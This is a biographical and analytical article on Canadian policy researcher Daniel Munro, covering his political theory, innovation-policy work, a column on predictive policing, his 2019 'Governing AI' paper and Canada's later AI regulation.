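# Daniel Munro: career in Canadian innovation policy and writing on AI

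## From political theory to the Conference Board of Canada, up to 2017

Daniel Munro is a Canadian policy researcher who works on innovation, skills and the ethics of technology. Munro trained as a political theorist and worked from 2008 to 2017 at the Conference Board of Canada, which publishes economic and policy research, before writing on artificial intelligence. *Daniel Munro*, an official biography from the University of Toronto's Munk School of Global Affairs and Public Policy, gives the fullest outline of this career. When the school last updated it, in July 2023, Munro was a senior fellow in its Innovation Policy Lab and also held posts at the research firm Shift Insights and the youth science charity Actua.

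Innovation policy is what governments do to help firms and researchers create new products and methods and put them to use. Examples include a tax credit for company research and a ministry's decision to be the first buyer of a new device. Innovation policy overlaps with science policy, which is public support for research and researchers, but a country can do well at one and badly at the other. For example, its universities may make discoveries that its firms never turn into anything they can sell.

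Other people share Munro's name, including a philosopher at Boston University who is easy to confuse with the policy researcher because both have ties to Toronto and an interest in AI. The philosopher took his doctorate at the University of Toronto, and his work on the imagination extends to conspiracy theories, religious thinking and artificial intelligence. The university's *Placement Practice Job Talk* (2021), a notice for a lecture on cults and conspiracies that December, introduced him as a recent graduate and postdoctoral fellow of the philosophy department. Papers by a Daniel Munro on epistemology or the philosophy of mind are very probably the philosopher's. The policy researcher's doctorate is in political science from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), whose library catalogues the dissertation under "Daniel K." Munro.

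### Political theory

Munro earned a B.A. at the University of Toronto, an M.A. at Western University in London, Ontario, and then a Ph.D. at MIT. The Munk School lists all three degrees as political science. *Daniel Munro*, an undated profile on the commercial staff directory The Org, lists the B.A. as politics and philosophy, which may be a fuller name for the same degree.

Munro's dissertation, *Justice and the demands of realism*, is dated February 2006. His adviser was Joshua Cohen, a political philosopher who helped develop the theory of deliberative democracy. In that theory, a law is legitimate because of reasons that citizens could accept after debating it as equals, not just because it won a vote.

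Munro examined the common complaint that theories of justice ask more of people than they will give. The complaint can be about motivation, since citizens may see what justice requires but lack the will to do it. It can also be about pluralism, since citizens with different moral and religious views may find nothing in their own outlook that supports the principles a philosopher proposes. Theorists who ignore these problems risk proposing principles that nobody will live by, but giving in to the complaint lets present opinion, including prejudice, decide what justice requires.

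Munro worked towards an answer through a critical reading of Jean-Jacques Rousseau, John Rawls and Jürgen Habermas. He argued that a conception of justice should attend to what citizens are capable of being moved by and to their reasonable worldviews, but should not automatically accommodate whatever they currently want or believe. Suppose most voters in a town resent paying for schools that serve a minority. Their resentment reflects their present preferences, and on Munro's view it is not by itself a reason to weaken a principle of equal schooling. Proof that people could never come to support the principle could be such a reason.

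Preferences can change, and Munro held that deliberative democracy can help change them. In this view, institutions that encourage citizens to deliberate can make them more reflective about their own motives and beliefs, and can help them acquire both the desire and the reasons to support just institutions. But those institutions will be stable only if citizens do acquire that motivation. Munro accepted this circularity and built the theory around it, arguing that just institutions and a just social ethos reinforce each other over time. Munro concluded that the limits on theorizing about justice should come from "political hope" and not from the status quo.

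A sceptic would question this loop, because a society with neither good institutions nor willing citizens has no obvious place to begin. Someone also has to decide which worldviews count as reasonable, and citizens often disagree about that.

Munro spent 2006–07 at Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario, as assistant professor of philosophy and as the Democracy and Diversity Postdoctoral Fellow in the university's Forum for Philosophy and Public Policy. Two articles continuing the dissertation's work came out soon afterwards. The first, *Norms, motives and radical democracy*, appeared in the *Journal of Political Philosophy* in 2007. There is little doubt that this Munro wrote it, because other scholars cite it under Daniel Munro's name, the Munk School lists the journal among those that have published Munro's work, and the Boston philosopher was then more than a decade away from finishing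 his doctorate.

The article is about the German philosopher Habermas, who holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in free and equal discussion. He called the perfected version of that discussion the ideal speech situation. Munro welcomed the democratic side of the theory, in which citizens discover the right norms by talking to one another rather than taking them from a philosopher. But a person can agree that a norm is right and still not act on it, and Munro argued that Habermas never solved this problem of motivation.

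Part of the argument is that people who are poor or frightened can hardly argue as equals with people who are neither, so a procedure meant to produce just norms seems to need a fair amount of substantive justice before it can start. Munro then examined how Habermas tries to take the burden off citizens. Habermas moves from discussion among citizens towards more impersonal discourses, and he relies on law, backed by penalties, so that the system can work whatever people's motives are. Munro found this unconvincing both as moral theory and as practice. Munro argued that motivation and political stability need citizens who take part and deliberate, and that institutions should be designed to develop their ability and commitment to do so. Munro thought this compatible with Habermas's own radical democratic ideal.

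A defender of Habermas could fairly reply that modern states are very large, that most people have little time for politics, and that law is useful because it lets strangers cooperate without first sharing a motive. How much participation Munro's remedy would need, and from how many citizens, is then a practical question as much as a philosophical one.

In *Integration Through Participation*, Munro (2008) considered the practical question of whether non-citizens who live in a city should be able to vote in its elections. The article appeared in the *Journal of International Migration and Integration*, another journal on the Munk School's list, and its theme fits the fellowship at Queen's.

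Munro's first argument was about legitimacy. Democracies are committed to giving people a chance to take part in decisions that affect their interests, and a city's decisions about buses or policing affect an immigrant who has lived there for three years much as they affect a citizen. Munro also argued that newcomers who take part in formal politics may develop the deliberative abilities and democratic commitments they will need as citizens, so that the local vote works as a "democratic citizen apprenticeship". Exclusion may hinder this and lead to cynicism or, sometimes, radicalism. Later work on immigrant voting cites Munro for the worry that people who must wait for citizenship before they can vote will come to see politics as best left to others.

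Munro acknowledged that taking part can be harder for newcomers, even if they can vote, because they tend to have lower incomes and social standing than other residents and some have not mastered an official language. But Munro argued that inclusive arrangements, though unconventional, may still offer the best hope of overcoming these obstacles.

Researchers can test whether voting has this effect, and the Swedish evidence is discouraging. *The Role of Local Voting Rights for Non-Naturalized Immigrants* studied whether immigrants who faced a shorter residency requirement for local elections were more likely to integrate politically, and found little compelling evidence that they were. The study compares earlier and later access to the vote in a country that grants it to non-citizens, so it cannot settle what happens where they never get it. Still, if the apprenticeship had a strong effect,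 starting it earlier should make some measurable difference. The argument from legitimacy is unaffected because it doesn't depend on voting changing anyone.

Munro also published in *Contemporary Political Theory* and *Ethics and Politics Review*, according to the Munk School.

### The Council of Canadian Academies and the Conference Board

In 2007 Munro moved from university philosophy to policy research, spending a year as a senior analyst at the Council of Canadian Academies. The Conference Board of Canada's biography of Munro describes the council as the federal government's arm's-length science assessment organisation.

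Munro worked at the Conference Board from 2008 to 2017. The Munk School gives Munro's title for the whole period as associate director of public policy, but according to the Conference Board, Munro worked for the Centre for Skills and Post-Secondary Education, the Centre for Business Innovation, and the Industry and Business Strategy division before joining the public policy group. These divisions cover both the training of workers and what firms do with them. The two subjects are related, since a firm gets little from a new machine until someone on the staff knows how to use it.

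Munro continued to work on ethics while at the Conference Board, lecturing on the subject at the University of Ottawa's Graduate School of Public and International Affairs. According to the Conference Board's biography, Munro also wrote and spoke on ethics, decision-making, risk and democracy for academic and public audiences. From 2016, Munro co-hosted a weekly radio programme on ethical questions.

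Munro's two official biographies differ on his earlier teaching. The Conference Board lists politics and philosophy courses at Harvard, Queen's, Toronto and Western. The Munk School lists Ottawa, Toronto and Western, and mentions Queen's separately as a post. Only the Conference Board mentions Harvard, and it gives no date. Munro may have taught there during his doctorate at MIT, which is in the same city, and the Munk School may have left it out to keep its list short. Both biographies record that he won Western's Award of Excellence in Undergraduate Teaching.

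### "The Politics of Innovation"

On 21 March 2017 Munro spoke on a panel in Toronto about Canada's place in world innovation. The programme is in the Munk School's *Innovation Policy in International Perspective* (2017). Mark Zachary Taylor, whose book *The Politics of Innovation* asks why some countries are better than others at science and technology, was to give the keynote. Munro would respond to Taylor and place Canada among innovative nations, and Sagi Dagan of Israel's innovation agency would speak from experience. The federal government was launching a new Innovation Agenda, and the organisers hoped to draw lessons for it. (The Munk School's write-up of *Innovation Policy in International Perspective* promotes Munro to "director" of public policy. Munro's own slides have "associate director".)

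*The Politics of Innovation* (Munro, 2017) is a slide deck that takes its title from Taylor's book. Munro began by asking why Canadians think they are so bad at innovation if they are so good at it, and who is right. Munro then presented the overall rankings from the Conference Board's report card on innovation, followed by the separate measures in three groups.

- Innovation capacity: research spending by universities and government as a share of the economy, the number of people with PhDs, and the number of researchers per 1,000 workers.
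- Innovation activity: the share of adults who are starting or have just started a business, new firms as a share of all active firms, venture capital, and what companies spend on research and development.
- Innovation results: international patent applications per million people, and labour productivity, the value that an hour of work produces.

Grouping the measures this way partly explains the puzzle. A country with strong universities and cautious companies will do well on the first list and poorly on the second, so people who look at different lists will reach opposite conclusions. Munro also separated entrepreneurial ambition from actual business creation. A country may have many people who intend to start a company and still produce few companies. The ambition figures come from the Global Entrepreneurship Monitor, an international survey, and the figures on new firms come from the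 Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. In Munro's chart of 13 economies, new firms ranged from about 3% to more than 16% of all active firms.

The productivity figures are the most telling in the deck. From 1981 to 2014, output per hour grew by an average of 1.46% a year in Canada, against 2.09% in the United States and 2.38% in the G7 group of large rich economies. Compounded over those 33 years, these rates would raise output per hour by about 61% in Canada and 98% in the United States.

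Israel's productivity growth rate was 1.58%, barely above Canada's, even though the panel's organisers had billed Israel's innovation agency as arguably the world's most successful since the 1970s. This complicates the view that innovation shows up directly in productivity. Munro closed this part of the talk by asking the audience whether Canadians should judge their performance against the world, selected peers, or the United States. The choice matters because Canada's productivity growth looks ordinary next to Israel's but persistently poor next to that of the United States. His slides do not include an answer.

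Munro's second puzzle came from Taylor's theory of "creative insecurity", which holds that countries innovate when external threats outweigh domestic quarrels, because only then will people accept the cost and disruption. *Creative Insecurity* (2025), an event page from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, gives South Korea, Israel and Finland as Taylor's examples. Munro asked whether Canada, if it really is a leading innovator, has a similar story. The slides used paintings to illustrate one. Benjamin West's painting of General Wolfe dying at Quebec, where the British defeated the French in 1759, introduced domestic rivalries. John Gast's *American Progress*, an allegory of the United States expanding westward, represented the external threat. The heading "Innovation to Become a Nation" followed.

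The story is appealing as history, but it has an obvious gap as an explanation of Canada in 2017, because the threat in the paintings had long since faded. ITIF made much the same observation in May 2025, when it said that nearness to the United States, a stable economy and plentiful resources had given Canada a sense of security that may have dulled its ambition. By then Donald Trump was threatening annexation and a trade war, and ITIF's event focused on whether these threats would push Canada to act. Taylor's theory gives some reason to expect that they would, but it also implies that the outcome depends on how united Canadians remain.

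Munro's third puzzle was why Canada lags in innovation, if it does, and what can be done about it. He named four problems. Canadian firms have trouble growing to scale, and their management is weak. Canadians tend to copy other countries' models instead of looking for their own niches in global value chains, the steps across many countries by which companies design, make and sell a product. They also persistently confuse science policy with innovation policy. A government that makes this mistake will respond to weak company performance by giving more money to laboratories, which even after ten years may have improved the laboratories but not the companies.

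The slides have charts for Canada's performance but none for these four causes, so the list reads more as an experienced analyst's judgement than as a finding. The causes also may not be independent, since weak management could be one reason firms fail to grow.

Munro wanted another question answered before anyone discussed policy tools: "Why should (or would) Canada innovate?" The bracketed "would" adds a question about motives to one about reasons. A subsidy or a tax credit makes innovation cheaper for a firm, but it does not give a comfortable firm much reason to want it. Munro had worked on the same gap between reasons and motives in the dissertation and the article on Habermas, where the issue was why citizens who recognise a just principle would act on it. None of the slides mentions this earlier work, but the way of thinking is recognisably the same.

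Munro ended the talk with two charts under the heading "Unequal Distribution of Innovation Benefits". One showed income inequality and the other showed relative poverty, the share of people living on less than half the median income, which ranged from 11.3% to 18.7% across the four cases in the chart. Such figures cover all of a country's income and reflect taxes, pensions and wages, so they are not evidence that innovation caused the gaps, but they do show that a country's innovation record, good or bad, does not determine how its people share the gains.

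## Technology ethics and the case for governing AI by its uses, from 2016

Munro co-hosted *The Ethics Lab*, a weekly radio programme on CityNews Ottawa, until 2021, according to the Munk School. It aired as part of a show presented by Mark Sutcliffe, who became the city's mayor in 2022. Maclean's magazine ran columns under the same name. One of them, on police use of software to predict crime, combined Munro's interests in ethics and new technology.

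After leaving the Conference Board, Munro joined the Munk School's Innovation Policy Lab as a visiting scholar and director of policy projects. The earliest dated record of those titles is from January 2019. A conference programme from later that year lists Munro as "Visiting Scholar in Innovation Studies" at the Munk School. A Munk School staff page from September 2022 or later lists Munro as a senior fellow and still as director of policy projects. By July 2023, the school's biography no longer mentioned the directorship, but listed the fellowship and a lectureship in the Master of Global Affairs programme. The Munk School directory still listed both posts in June 2026.

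### Predictive policing

The column, *The ethics of police using technology to predict future crimes*, must date from between spring 2017 and January 2019. Munro signed it as a Munk School scholar, so he wrote it after his move from the Conference Board, and he linked to it in a January 2019 paper.

Predictive policing uses data on past crime to forecast where crime will happen, so that police can send patrols there. The data can also include arrests, calls from the public, the location of bars and bus stops, and the phases of the moon. Munro thought the evidence on whether it works was mixed. Some studies found no effect or a short-lived one, and others found large and lasting falls in crime. He expected the technique to improve, so most of the column is about problems that would remain even if it did.

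One problem is that police data record what the police did as well as what criminals did. Munro's example was a simulation of drug policing in Oakland, California, which appears to be one Kristian Lum and William Isaac published in October 2016. *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), a summary from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, explains the method. The researchers fed the Oakland police's drug crime records into a real predictive algorithm and noted where it would have sent officers. They then estimated how many drug users lived in each part of the city from public health and census data. The algorithm would have sent police almost entirely to poorer neighbourhoods with large minority populations, although drug use was spread widely across Oakland. The comparison assumes that people commit drug offences where they live, an assumption that is less reliable for street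 dealing than for possession.

In a hypothetical example of this loop, two districts have equal populations and equal amounts of drug offending, but police made 200 arrests last year in the first and only 50 in the second because they patrolled the first more heavily. The force buys software that assigns 100 officers in proportion to past arrests, so 80 go to the first district and 20 to the second. If officers in both districts average 2.5 arrests each, next year's figures will again be 200 and 50, exactly as the software predicted. The arrest figures alone would not show that drug offending is equal in the two districts.

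In this version the bias persists but doesn't grow. Munro's next point suggests how it could. An officer who sees a nervous 16-year-old cutting through a backyard may assume the teenager is taking a short cut to school if the neighbourhood is "low-risk", but may assume a crime and step in if it is "high-risk". Munro called this anchoring, the tendency to interpret new evidence in light of a first estimate. If the label leads each officer in the first district to make 10% more arrests than an officer in the second, the ratio of arrests rises from 4:1 to 4.4:1 after one year and 4.84:1 after two.

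The source of the data matters too. If half of the recorded offences come from residents' calls, and those calls reflect true offending, the first district's share of patrols falls from 80% to 65% in the next round and 57.5% in the one after. The Oakland result is therefore a stronger argument against predicting drug crime, which police mostly find by looking for it, than against predicting burglary, which victims usually report. Police in Vancouver forecast burglary with a tool called GeoDASH, according to Vice's *Police Across Canada Are Using Predictive Policing Algorithms, Report Finds*.

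Munro's last objection would apply even to an accurate and unbiased system. As the models take in more data and become harder to follow, police become less able to explain why they are in one street and not another. Munro held that the use of force in a liberal democracy needs "reasons that the public can understand and could accept". Munro was applying the deliberative democrat's test of legitimacy, familiar from training in political theory, to decisions about where police patrol.

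Munro worried that using prediction in policing would give old suspicions unwarranted statistical authority. An experienced sergeant's hunch may be just as hard to explain as a prediction, but a lawyer can question the sergeant in court, and few people mistake a hunch for science.

Munro ended the column unsure whether predictive policing could become both effective and ethical, and he did not call for a ban. Several American cities soon gave it up. According to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, Los Angeles ended its decade-long use of the PredPol system in spring 2020 after years of local resistance, Santa Cruz banned the technology that June, and Oakland's council voted to do the same in January 2021. These decisions are weak evidence about the quality of the forecasts, but they fit a principle Munro took from Robert Peel, the founder of London's police, that officers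 can do their work only with public approval.

### "Governing AI"

In January 2019 the Public Policy Forum, a Canadian think tank, published Munro's main paper on AI, *Governing AI*, in a series of 12 papers on disruptive change. In it, Munro asked how Canada could benefit from AI without leaving people exposed to its harms. The magazine Policy Options published a shorter version, *Navigating the risks and rewards of governing AI*, on 11 January.

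The argument has five steps:

1. AI promises large benefits, though nobody can yet say exactly what they will be.
2. Some uses of AI already cause harm.
3. Leaving AI alone would let the harm continue, and holding it back until the risks are understood would delay the benefits.
4. AI is a platform for many different applications, and its risks arise only in those applications.
5. Governments should therefore let the technology develop, and assess and control the risks of each application as they appear.

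Munro's approach is incremental risk management. The benefits he had in mind were mostly practical, such as better diagnosis of breast cancer and melanoma, fewer accidents at work, and loans for people with no credit history.

Munro sorted the harms into four kinds. The first is bias, again illustrated by predictive policing. The second is safety, which ranges from trading software that malfunctions and causes huge losses to weapons that kill without meaningful human control. The third is privacy and consent, since developers need enormous amounts of data and do not always ask the people it comes from. The fourth is explainability and accountability. A lender might score applicants by comparing their browsing history with that of people who defaulted, and then be unable to tell a rejected applicant what was wrong with their history. Munro thought this would be especially awkward for governments,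 which owe citizens a justification for their decisions.

The paper's summary mentions job losses from automation as a risk, but they are not among these four, and none of the proposals deals with them directly.

The third step, rejecting precaution because of what would be lost through delay, is the most briefly argued. It is persuasive for a faulty loan model, because the lender can withdraw the model and compensate the applicants. It is less persuasive where the harm would be permanent, as it could be with autonomous weapons, which are on Munro's own list. A supporter of precaution would say that waiting is most valuable in those cases. Munro could reply that a context-sensitive approach allows very strict rules for weapons and relaxed ones for spam filters, which a single rule for all AI does not.

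Munro also gave advocates of innovation a reason to want controls. The paper argues that experience with earlier technologies shows innovation can't go ahead until the public has some confidence in how a government manages risk. On this view, a country that ignores the risks may suffer the harm and still fail to develop the industry.

### Does risk arise only in applications?

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, which can mean two things. The first is that AI hurts people only when somebody uses it for something, which is nearly true. The second is that governments can therefore wait for a use before assessing the risk, which does not follow. Governments inspect laboratories that store dangerous viruses without waiting for one to escape and hurt someone.

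Munro's own list includes an exception even to the weaker claim. A company that collects people's data without consent to train a system wrongs them before the system has any application.

When Munro was writing, most AI systems did one job, so the developer of a credit-scoring model, for example, knew how it would be used. Companies now train general-purpose models that can write software, answer medical questions or argue for a political candidate, and they release them before anyone has chosen among these uses. A flaw in such a model passes into every product built on it. A hospital that buys one of these products can examine how its own staff use it, but cannot easily check how another company trained the underlying model. If the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, nobody can recall it. The shorter version of the paper says that governments should leave the theoretical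 development of AI "largely unhindered". Today that would exempt from regulation the stage at which developers decide much of what a model can do.

European Union lawmakers have run into this problem. Their AI Act sorts uses by risk, which is close to Munro's approach, but since August 2025 it has also placed duties on companies that supply general-purpose models, regardless of how customers use them. Competition among developers and states also creates risks that a review of a single application, such as one in a benefits office or clinic, would miss. In *Canada’s AI Strategy Is Missing a Foreign Policy* (2026), Marijan warns that rivalry between great powers can speed up unsafe deployment and add to geopolitical instability.

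Munro's paper offers a partial reply. It proposes a national council that would monitor trends in AI research and applications and regularly assess the risks of new applications. The council could have noticed general-purpose models early and told the government that reviewing them one use at a time was no longer enough. It could also have treated the release of a model as an application. That would stretch the meaning of "application", but it would be consistent with Munro's aim of fitting the controls to the case.

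The reply answers only part of the objection, because the council would have had no power to delay a release or demand a company's test results. It could have anticipated the problem and reported on it. The premise holds up well for the loan, policing and benefits systems that Munro discussed, but a government that relied on it alone today would start too late.

### The proposals and the two new bodies

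Munro started from the view that Canada had a plan for AI research but almost none for AI risk. The Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy of 2017 received $125 million in federal funding, and Blair Attard-Frost, a researcher on AI governance, says it made Canada the first country with a national AI strategy. Munro pointed out that the strategy's expected results included nothing on ethics or governance. When asked how it would regulate AI, the federal innovation ministry cited only existing law, including the Charter of Rights and Freedoms and the privacy act for private companies.

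Munro made four policy proposals:

- A declaration on responsible AI, which could build on the Montreal Declaration, an existing statement of principles. It would tell companies and civil servants to put values such as fairness, safety and health first.
- A fuller national strategy, with money for work on the ethical, legal and social side of AI.
- A compulsory algorithm impact assessment before anyone uses AI in sensitive areas such as health care, education, public safety and government benefits. The assessors would look at the risks and benefits and also at how these fall on different groups.
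- A possible right to an explanation when an AI system makes a decision that seriously affects someone's interests.

Munro was cautious about the last of these. The paper says that European data protection law only "arguably" creates such a right, and that Canadians would have to discuss whether the right should exist and whether engineers could deliver it. The Policy Options version is a little firmer and says that organisations should be ready to explain how and why their systems reached a decision.

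Two new bodies of technical, legal and ethical experts would do this work. One, the AI risk governance council, would draft the declaration and the strategy, monitor and assess risks, advise government and industry, and coordinate discussion between sectors and levels of government. Munro suggested making it a permanent arm of the Council of Canadian Academies, where he had worked a decade earlier, because that organisation already had experience bringing experts together.

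The algorithm impact assessment agency would assess particular systems when federal, provincial and territorial ministries considered it necessary or desirable, and would ensure that applications respected people's rights. Including the provinces was sensible, as they run most of Canada's health care and schooling. But the agency would depend on ministries to send it work, and a ministry that is keen on a new system has little reason to request an assessment. The paper also gives the agency no stated power to block a system or fine its owner, so it is unclear how it would protect people's rights if a ministry or a bank ignored its findings.

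### What Canada has done since

Canada came closest to Munro's proposals on impact assessment. The federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019, requires departments to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before using an automated system to make or support certain administrative decisions. The assessment places the system at one of four levels, and higher levels require stricter safeguards, such as outside review or a human making the final decision. Departments must also give the people affected a meaningful explanation of the outcome.

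According to Munro's paper, the Treasury Board, the department responsible for the directive, was already consulting on AI in government and federal analysts were working on impact assessment, so the paper may not have prompted the directive. The directive is also narrower than Munro's proposal, since it does not cover provincial hospitals, schools or private lenders. Departments fill in the assessments themselves, so no independent agency does the job Munro described. Quebec has gone further on explanations by allowing people, since 2023, to ask a company for the main reasons behind a fully automated decision about them.

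Ottawa tried to cover private companies with the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in June 2022. The bill was the closest federal equivalent to Munro's rules for business. It would have regulated "high-impact" systems, a category that depended largely on use. The Dais, a think tank at Toronto Metropolitan University, and other groups told the House of Commons industry committee that the bill needed changes to serve its purpose. In late 2023 the minister proposed amendments that included separate duties for general-purpose systems, so the weakness in a purely use-based approach came up in Canada too. The bill died in January 2025 when the prime minister prorogued Parliament.

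In May 2019, the Canadian government set up an Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence, with members from universities and industry, to advise it on how to build on the country's strengths in AI and ensure that growth reflects Canadian values. The council reports to the innovation minister, whereas Munro wanted the council in the paper to be at arm's length from government and to assess risks regularly. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which the government launched in November 2024 to study the dangers of advanced AI, does some of this risk assessment. However, it is a research body inside government and has no general duty to review applications.

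The fuller strategy took longest, with Prime Minister Mark Carney's government releasing *AI for All* on 4 June 2026. In December 2025, Schwanen (2025) was still urging Ottawa, in *The Timidity Danger in AI Regulation*, to balance protection from misuse against leeway for companies and universities, almost exactly the problem Munro had set out seven years before. Marijan describes the strategy's priorities as economic competitiveness, Canadian control over data and infrastructure, and public trust in AI. Trust was one of Munro's themes and was missing from the expected results of 2017. Marijan also complains that the government has not explained what it means by "Canadian values" or how it would uphold them under economic pressure, which a declaration of the kind Munro proposed could have done.

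### Later writing on AI

Munro has not published a sequel to "Governing AI". Of the seven articles by Munro that Policy Options lists from 2018 to 2022, only the one from January 2019 is about governing AI, judging by their titles. The others are mostly about innovation, and one from 2018, with Creig Lamb, is about learning to love robots. Munro also writes for CIGI Online, the magazine of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, according to the Munk School's biography, but no article there by Munro on AI has been found. More recently, *Measuring Innovation in the Age of Intangibles* (Munro and Lamb, 2025) deals with patents and technology adoption, and the charity Actua, where Munro directs research, surveyed young people, parents and teachers about AI in 2025.

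Munro's recent comments on AI have been brief and informal. In December 2025, when his profile on the social network Bluesky still listed the Munk School fellowship, he joked there that if AI were really about improving lives, and not about concentrating economic and political power, it would be doing his work while he went skating. A few days earlier he had commented on trials in which conversations with AI shifted people's political support by two to three points, with about a third of the effect lasting a month. He called the results "just stunning" and said it was harder to work out what to do about them.

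Neither these remarks nor the 2019 paper covers loss of control over advanced AI, in which systems pursue their own aims and people can no longer correct them or shut them down. Munro comes closest in the passage on weapons without meaningful human control, where the worry is that armed forces will choose to hand over the decision to kill.

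## Skills, inclusive innovation and Shift Insights, from 2019

From 2017 to 2021 Munro was a fellow of the Brookfield Institute for Innovation + Entrepreneurship, a policy institute at the then Ryerson University in Toronto. The post led to much of his later work on skills and technology. In 2018 he wrote *Better, Faster, Stronger*, a Brookfield report on automation in Ontario, with Viet Vu and Creig Lamb. Lamb later became his business partner.

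In 2019 the Public Policy Forum published Munro's *Skills, training and lifelong learning*, the first report from Brave New Work, a three-year project on how work is changing and what this means for Canadians. Munro assessed the strengths and weaknesses of training in Canada and reviewed models from other countries. Training is a common response to job losses from automation, which "Governing AI", published by the Forum the same year, had listed as a risk without proposing any way to deal with them.

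### The Inclusive Innovation Monitor

The Brookfield Institute and the Innovation Policy Lab then built the Inclusive Innovation Monitor, a collection of statistics on how well Canada innovates, who takes part and who gains. *An Inclusive Innovation Monitor for Canada* (Munro, March 2020) set out the plan, and *Inclusive Innovation Monitor* (Munro and Zachariah, February 2021) reported the results. Joshua Zachariah was an economist at the Brookfield Institute.

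They define innovation as developing or adopting a new or improved product, service or process, and creating economic or social value by doing so. The innovation need not be new to the world, so a bakery that installs an ordinary stock-control program and wastes less flour is innovating.

Innovation is inclusive, on their account, if it meets three conditions:

- Everyone has the opportunity to participate as a worker in a good job, as an entrepreneur if they choose, and as a consumer with enough money for a good life.
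- The benefits and harms of innovation fall fairly on different people.
- People can take part in decisions about the priorities, direction and regulation of innovation.

Munro adapted these conditions from the British innovation foundation Nesta. He did not fully define "good", "decent" or "fair", arguing that their definitions should be decided through democratic deliberation, a view consistent with his MIT dissertation. He also borrowed a practical point from the economist Anthony Atkinson, that people can agree present inequality is too high without agreeing how much would be acceptable.

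The Monitor has more than 30 indicators, mostly from the OECD and Statistics Canada, in three groups: opportunities, activities and outcomes. The figures below, mostly from 2015 to 2018, compare Canada with the OECD on several measures of innovation.

| Measure | Canada | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| University and college research, share of GDP | 0.65% | 0.41% |
| Business research, share of GDP | 0.8% | 1.7% |
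| Investment in information and communications technology, share of GDP | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| New firms, share of active firms | 8% | 10.5% |
| Firms taking orders online | 18.5% | 23% |
| Output per hour worked, US dollars | 52.15 | 54.44 |

Canada did best on education and enthusiasm for entrepreneurship. About 58% of its working-age adults had a post-secondary qualification, the highest share in the OECD, though this was mostly because so many had gone to college rather than university. Canada also led its peers in the share of adults starting a business or intending to, at 18.2%. But its share of new firms was modest, which reflects the gap between ambition and business creation that Munro had described in the 2017 talk.

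Contrary to the usual account of Canadian innovation, 66% of Canadian firms reported a new or improved product or process in 2017, a higher share than in any other country compared. Munro and Zachariah suggested that Canadian respondents may interpret "new" more loosely than respondents elsewhere. They also thought that Canadian firms, many of which supply commodities and cheap manufactured goods, may innovate mainly by making their plants more efficient. Canadian firms earned only about the OECD average share of revenue from new products, which is consistent with either explanation.

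The figures on inclusion were mixed too. Men earned 47% more than women on average in 2016. Among employed men, 7.8% worked in technology-intensive occupations, compared with 2.1% of employed women. Black Canadians earned $13,386 less than people outside the census category of "visible minorities", but men in that category were more likely than other men to hold a technology job (11.7% compared with 6.8%).

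Canada looked better on social mobility. Its score for the link between parents' and children's earnings was 0.19, against 0.47 in the United States. The child of a parent who earns 10% more than another can expect to earn roughly 1.9% more in Canada and 4.7% more in the United States.

The Monitor is weakest on some of the questions it was meant to answer. Munro and Zachariah could not find good data on the sex or race of Canadian researchers, or on who receives venture capital, and most of their recommendations ask statistical agencies to collect more. None of the indicators in their report covers the third condition, whether people have a say in decisions about innovation. Nearly all the data also predate the pandemic, so Munro and Zachariah offered them as a baseline. Others have used this baseline, including Onside, whose *Inclusive Innovation Indicators* applies the national project's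 data to Nova Scotia.

### "Unjust and unwise"

Munro's discussion paper concludes that an innovation agenda that neglects equity and inclusion is "both unjust and unwise", for separate reasons. He repeated the phrase that October in a Hill Times article, *Time for a more inclusive innovation economy* (2020).

The argument about justice is that if a country grows richer through innovation while some of its people gain nothing or are harmed, it should ask whether firms and governments could arrange things more fairly.

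The argument about prudence is that exclusion also makes innovation worse. People without money or education cannot develop or use their talents. Teams whose members have similar backgrounds consider fewer possibilities. Wealthy people save more of their income, so concentrated wealth can reduce spending, including on new products. And people who see no benefit may come to resent science and stop supporting public funding for it, a point for which Munro cited Taylor's *The Politics of Innovation*.

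Munro and Zachariah gave biased AI systems as a recent example of what can happen when developers lack the knowledge and experience of the people their products affect.

The Monitor's own figures don't fit the second argument well. Of the countries it compares, the United States has the most concentrated wealth, with the richest 1% holding 42.5%. But American firms attract three times as much venture capital as Canadian firms relative to the size of the economy, and American workers produce $18.62 more per hour than Canadian workers. Munro could fairly reply that the United States might do better still if it were more equal, and that countries differ in too many ways for such a comparison to settle much, but the argument would then need other evidence. Some of the evidence he cites links diversity to company performance, but that link may exist because successful companies find it easier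 to recruit widely.

The discussion paper says only that unequal economies "appear" to innovate less well, and that its framework is provisional and not a causal model. It also warns against caring more about the numbers than about what they stand for. A rise in patents, for example, may reflect more legal work rather than more ideas. As with Munro's earlier case for letting immigrants vote in cities, the argument from justice holds even if the hoped-for effects turn out to be small.

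### Shift Insights

Munro and Lamb founded Shift Insights, a research firm on innovation, technology and skills, probably in 2021 or 2022. Munro's biography in the Monitor of February 2021 does not mention the firm, but by September 2022 it was a partner in a published report. Policy Options' *Creig Lamb* (2017), an author page that the magazine has since updated, lists Lamb as the firm's co-director. Lamb had worked at the Brookfield Institute, and the two had been writing together since at least 2018.

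The clearest example of outside work is for Mitacs, a Canadian non-profit that places students and postdoctoral researchers in internships with organisations and is supported by the federal and British Columbia governments. Since the firm began, Munro and Lamb's best-documented joint work has been on skills, technology adoption and the measurement of innovation, with AI included as one technology among others.

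Munro was still co-director in December 2025, according to his Bluesky profile. *Dan Munro*, a page on the website of the federally funded Future Skills Centre, still listed him as "Co-Founder & Principal" in July 2026.

### "Sharpening Canada's Skills Advantage"

*Sharpening Canada's Skills Advantage* (Munro and Lamb, 2022), a report for Mitacs, was the first in a series on skills for innovation. It starts from the familiar puzzle that Canada has one of the world's best-educated populations but innovates less than its peers. Munro and Lamb proposed that a high overall level of education is not enough, and asked which skills each kind of innovation requires.

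They surveyed 608 interns and 164 organisations that had taken on interns through two Mitacs programmes. The organisations said whether their innovation was a product, a service, a process, or technology for their own use, and what stage it had reached. They then rated how important each skill was for at least one team member to have, and for the intern in particular. The interns reported which skills they used and how confident they felt in them.

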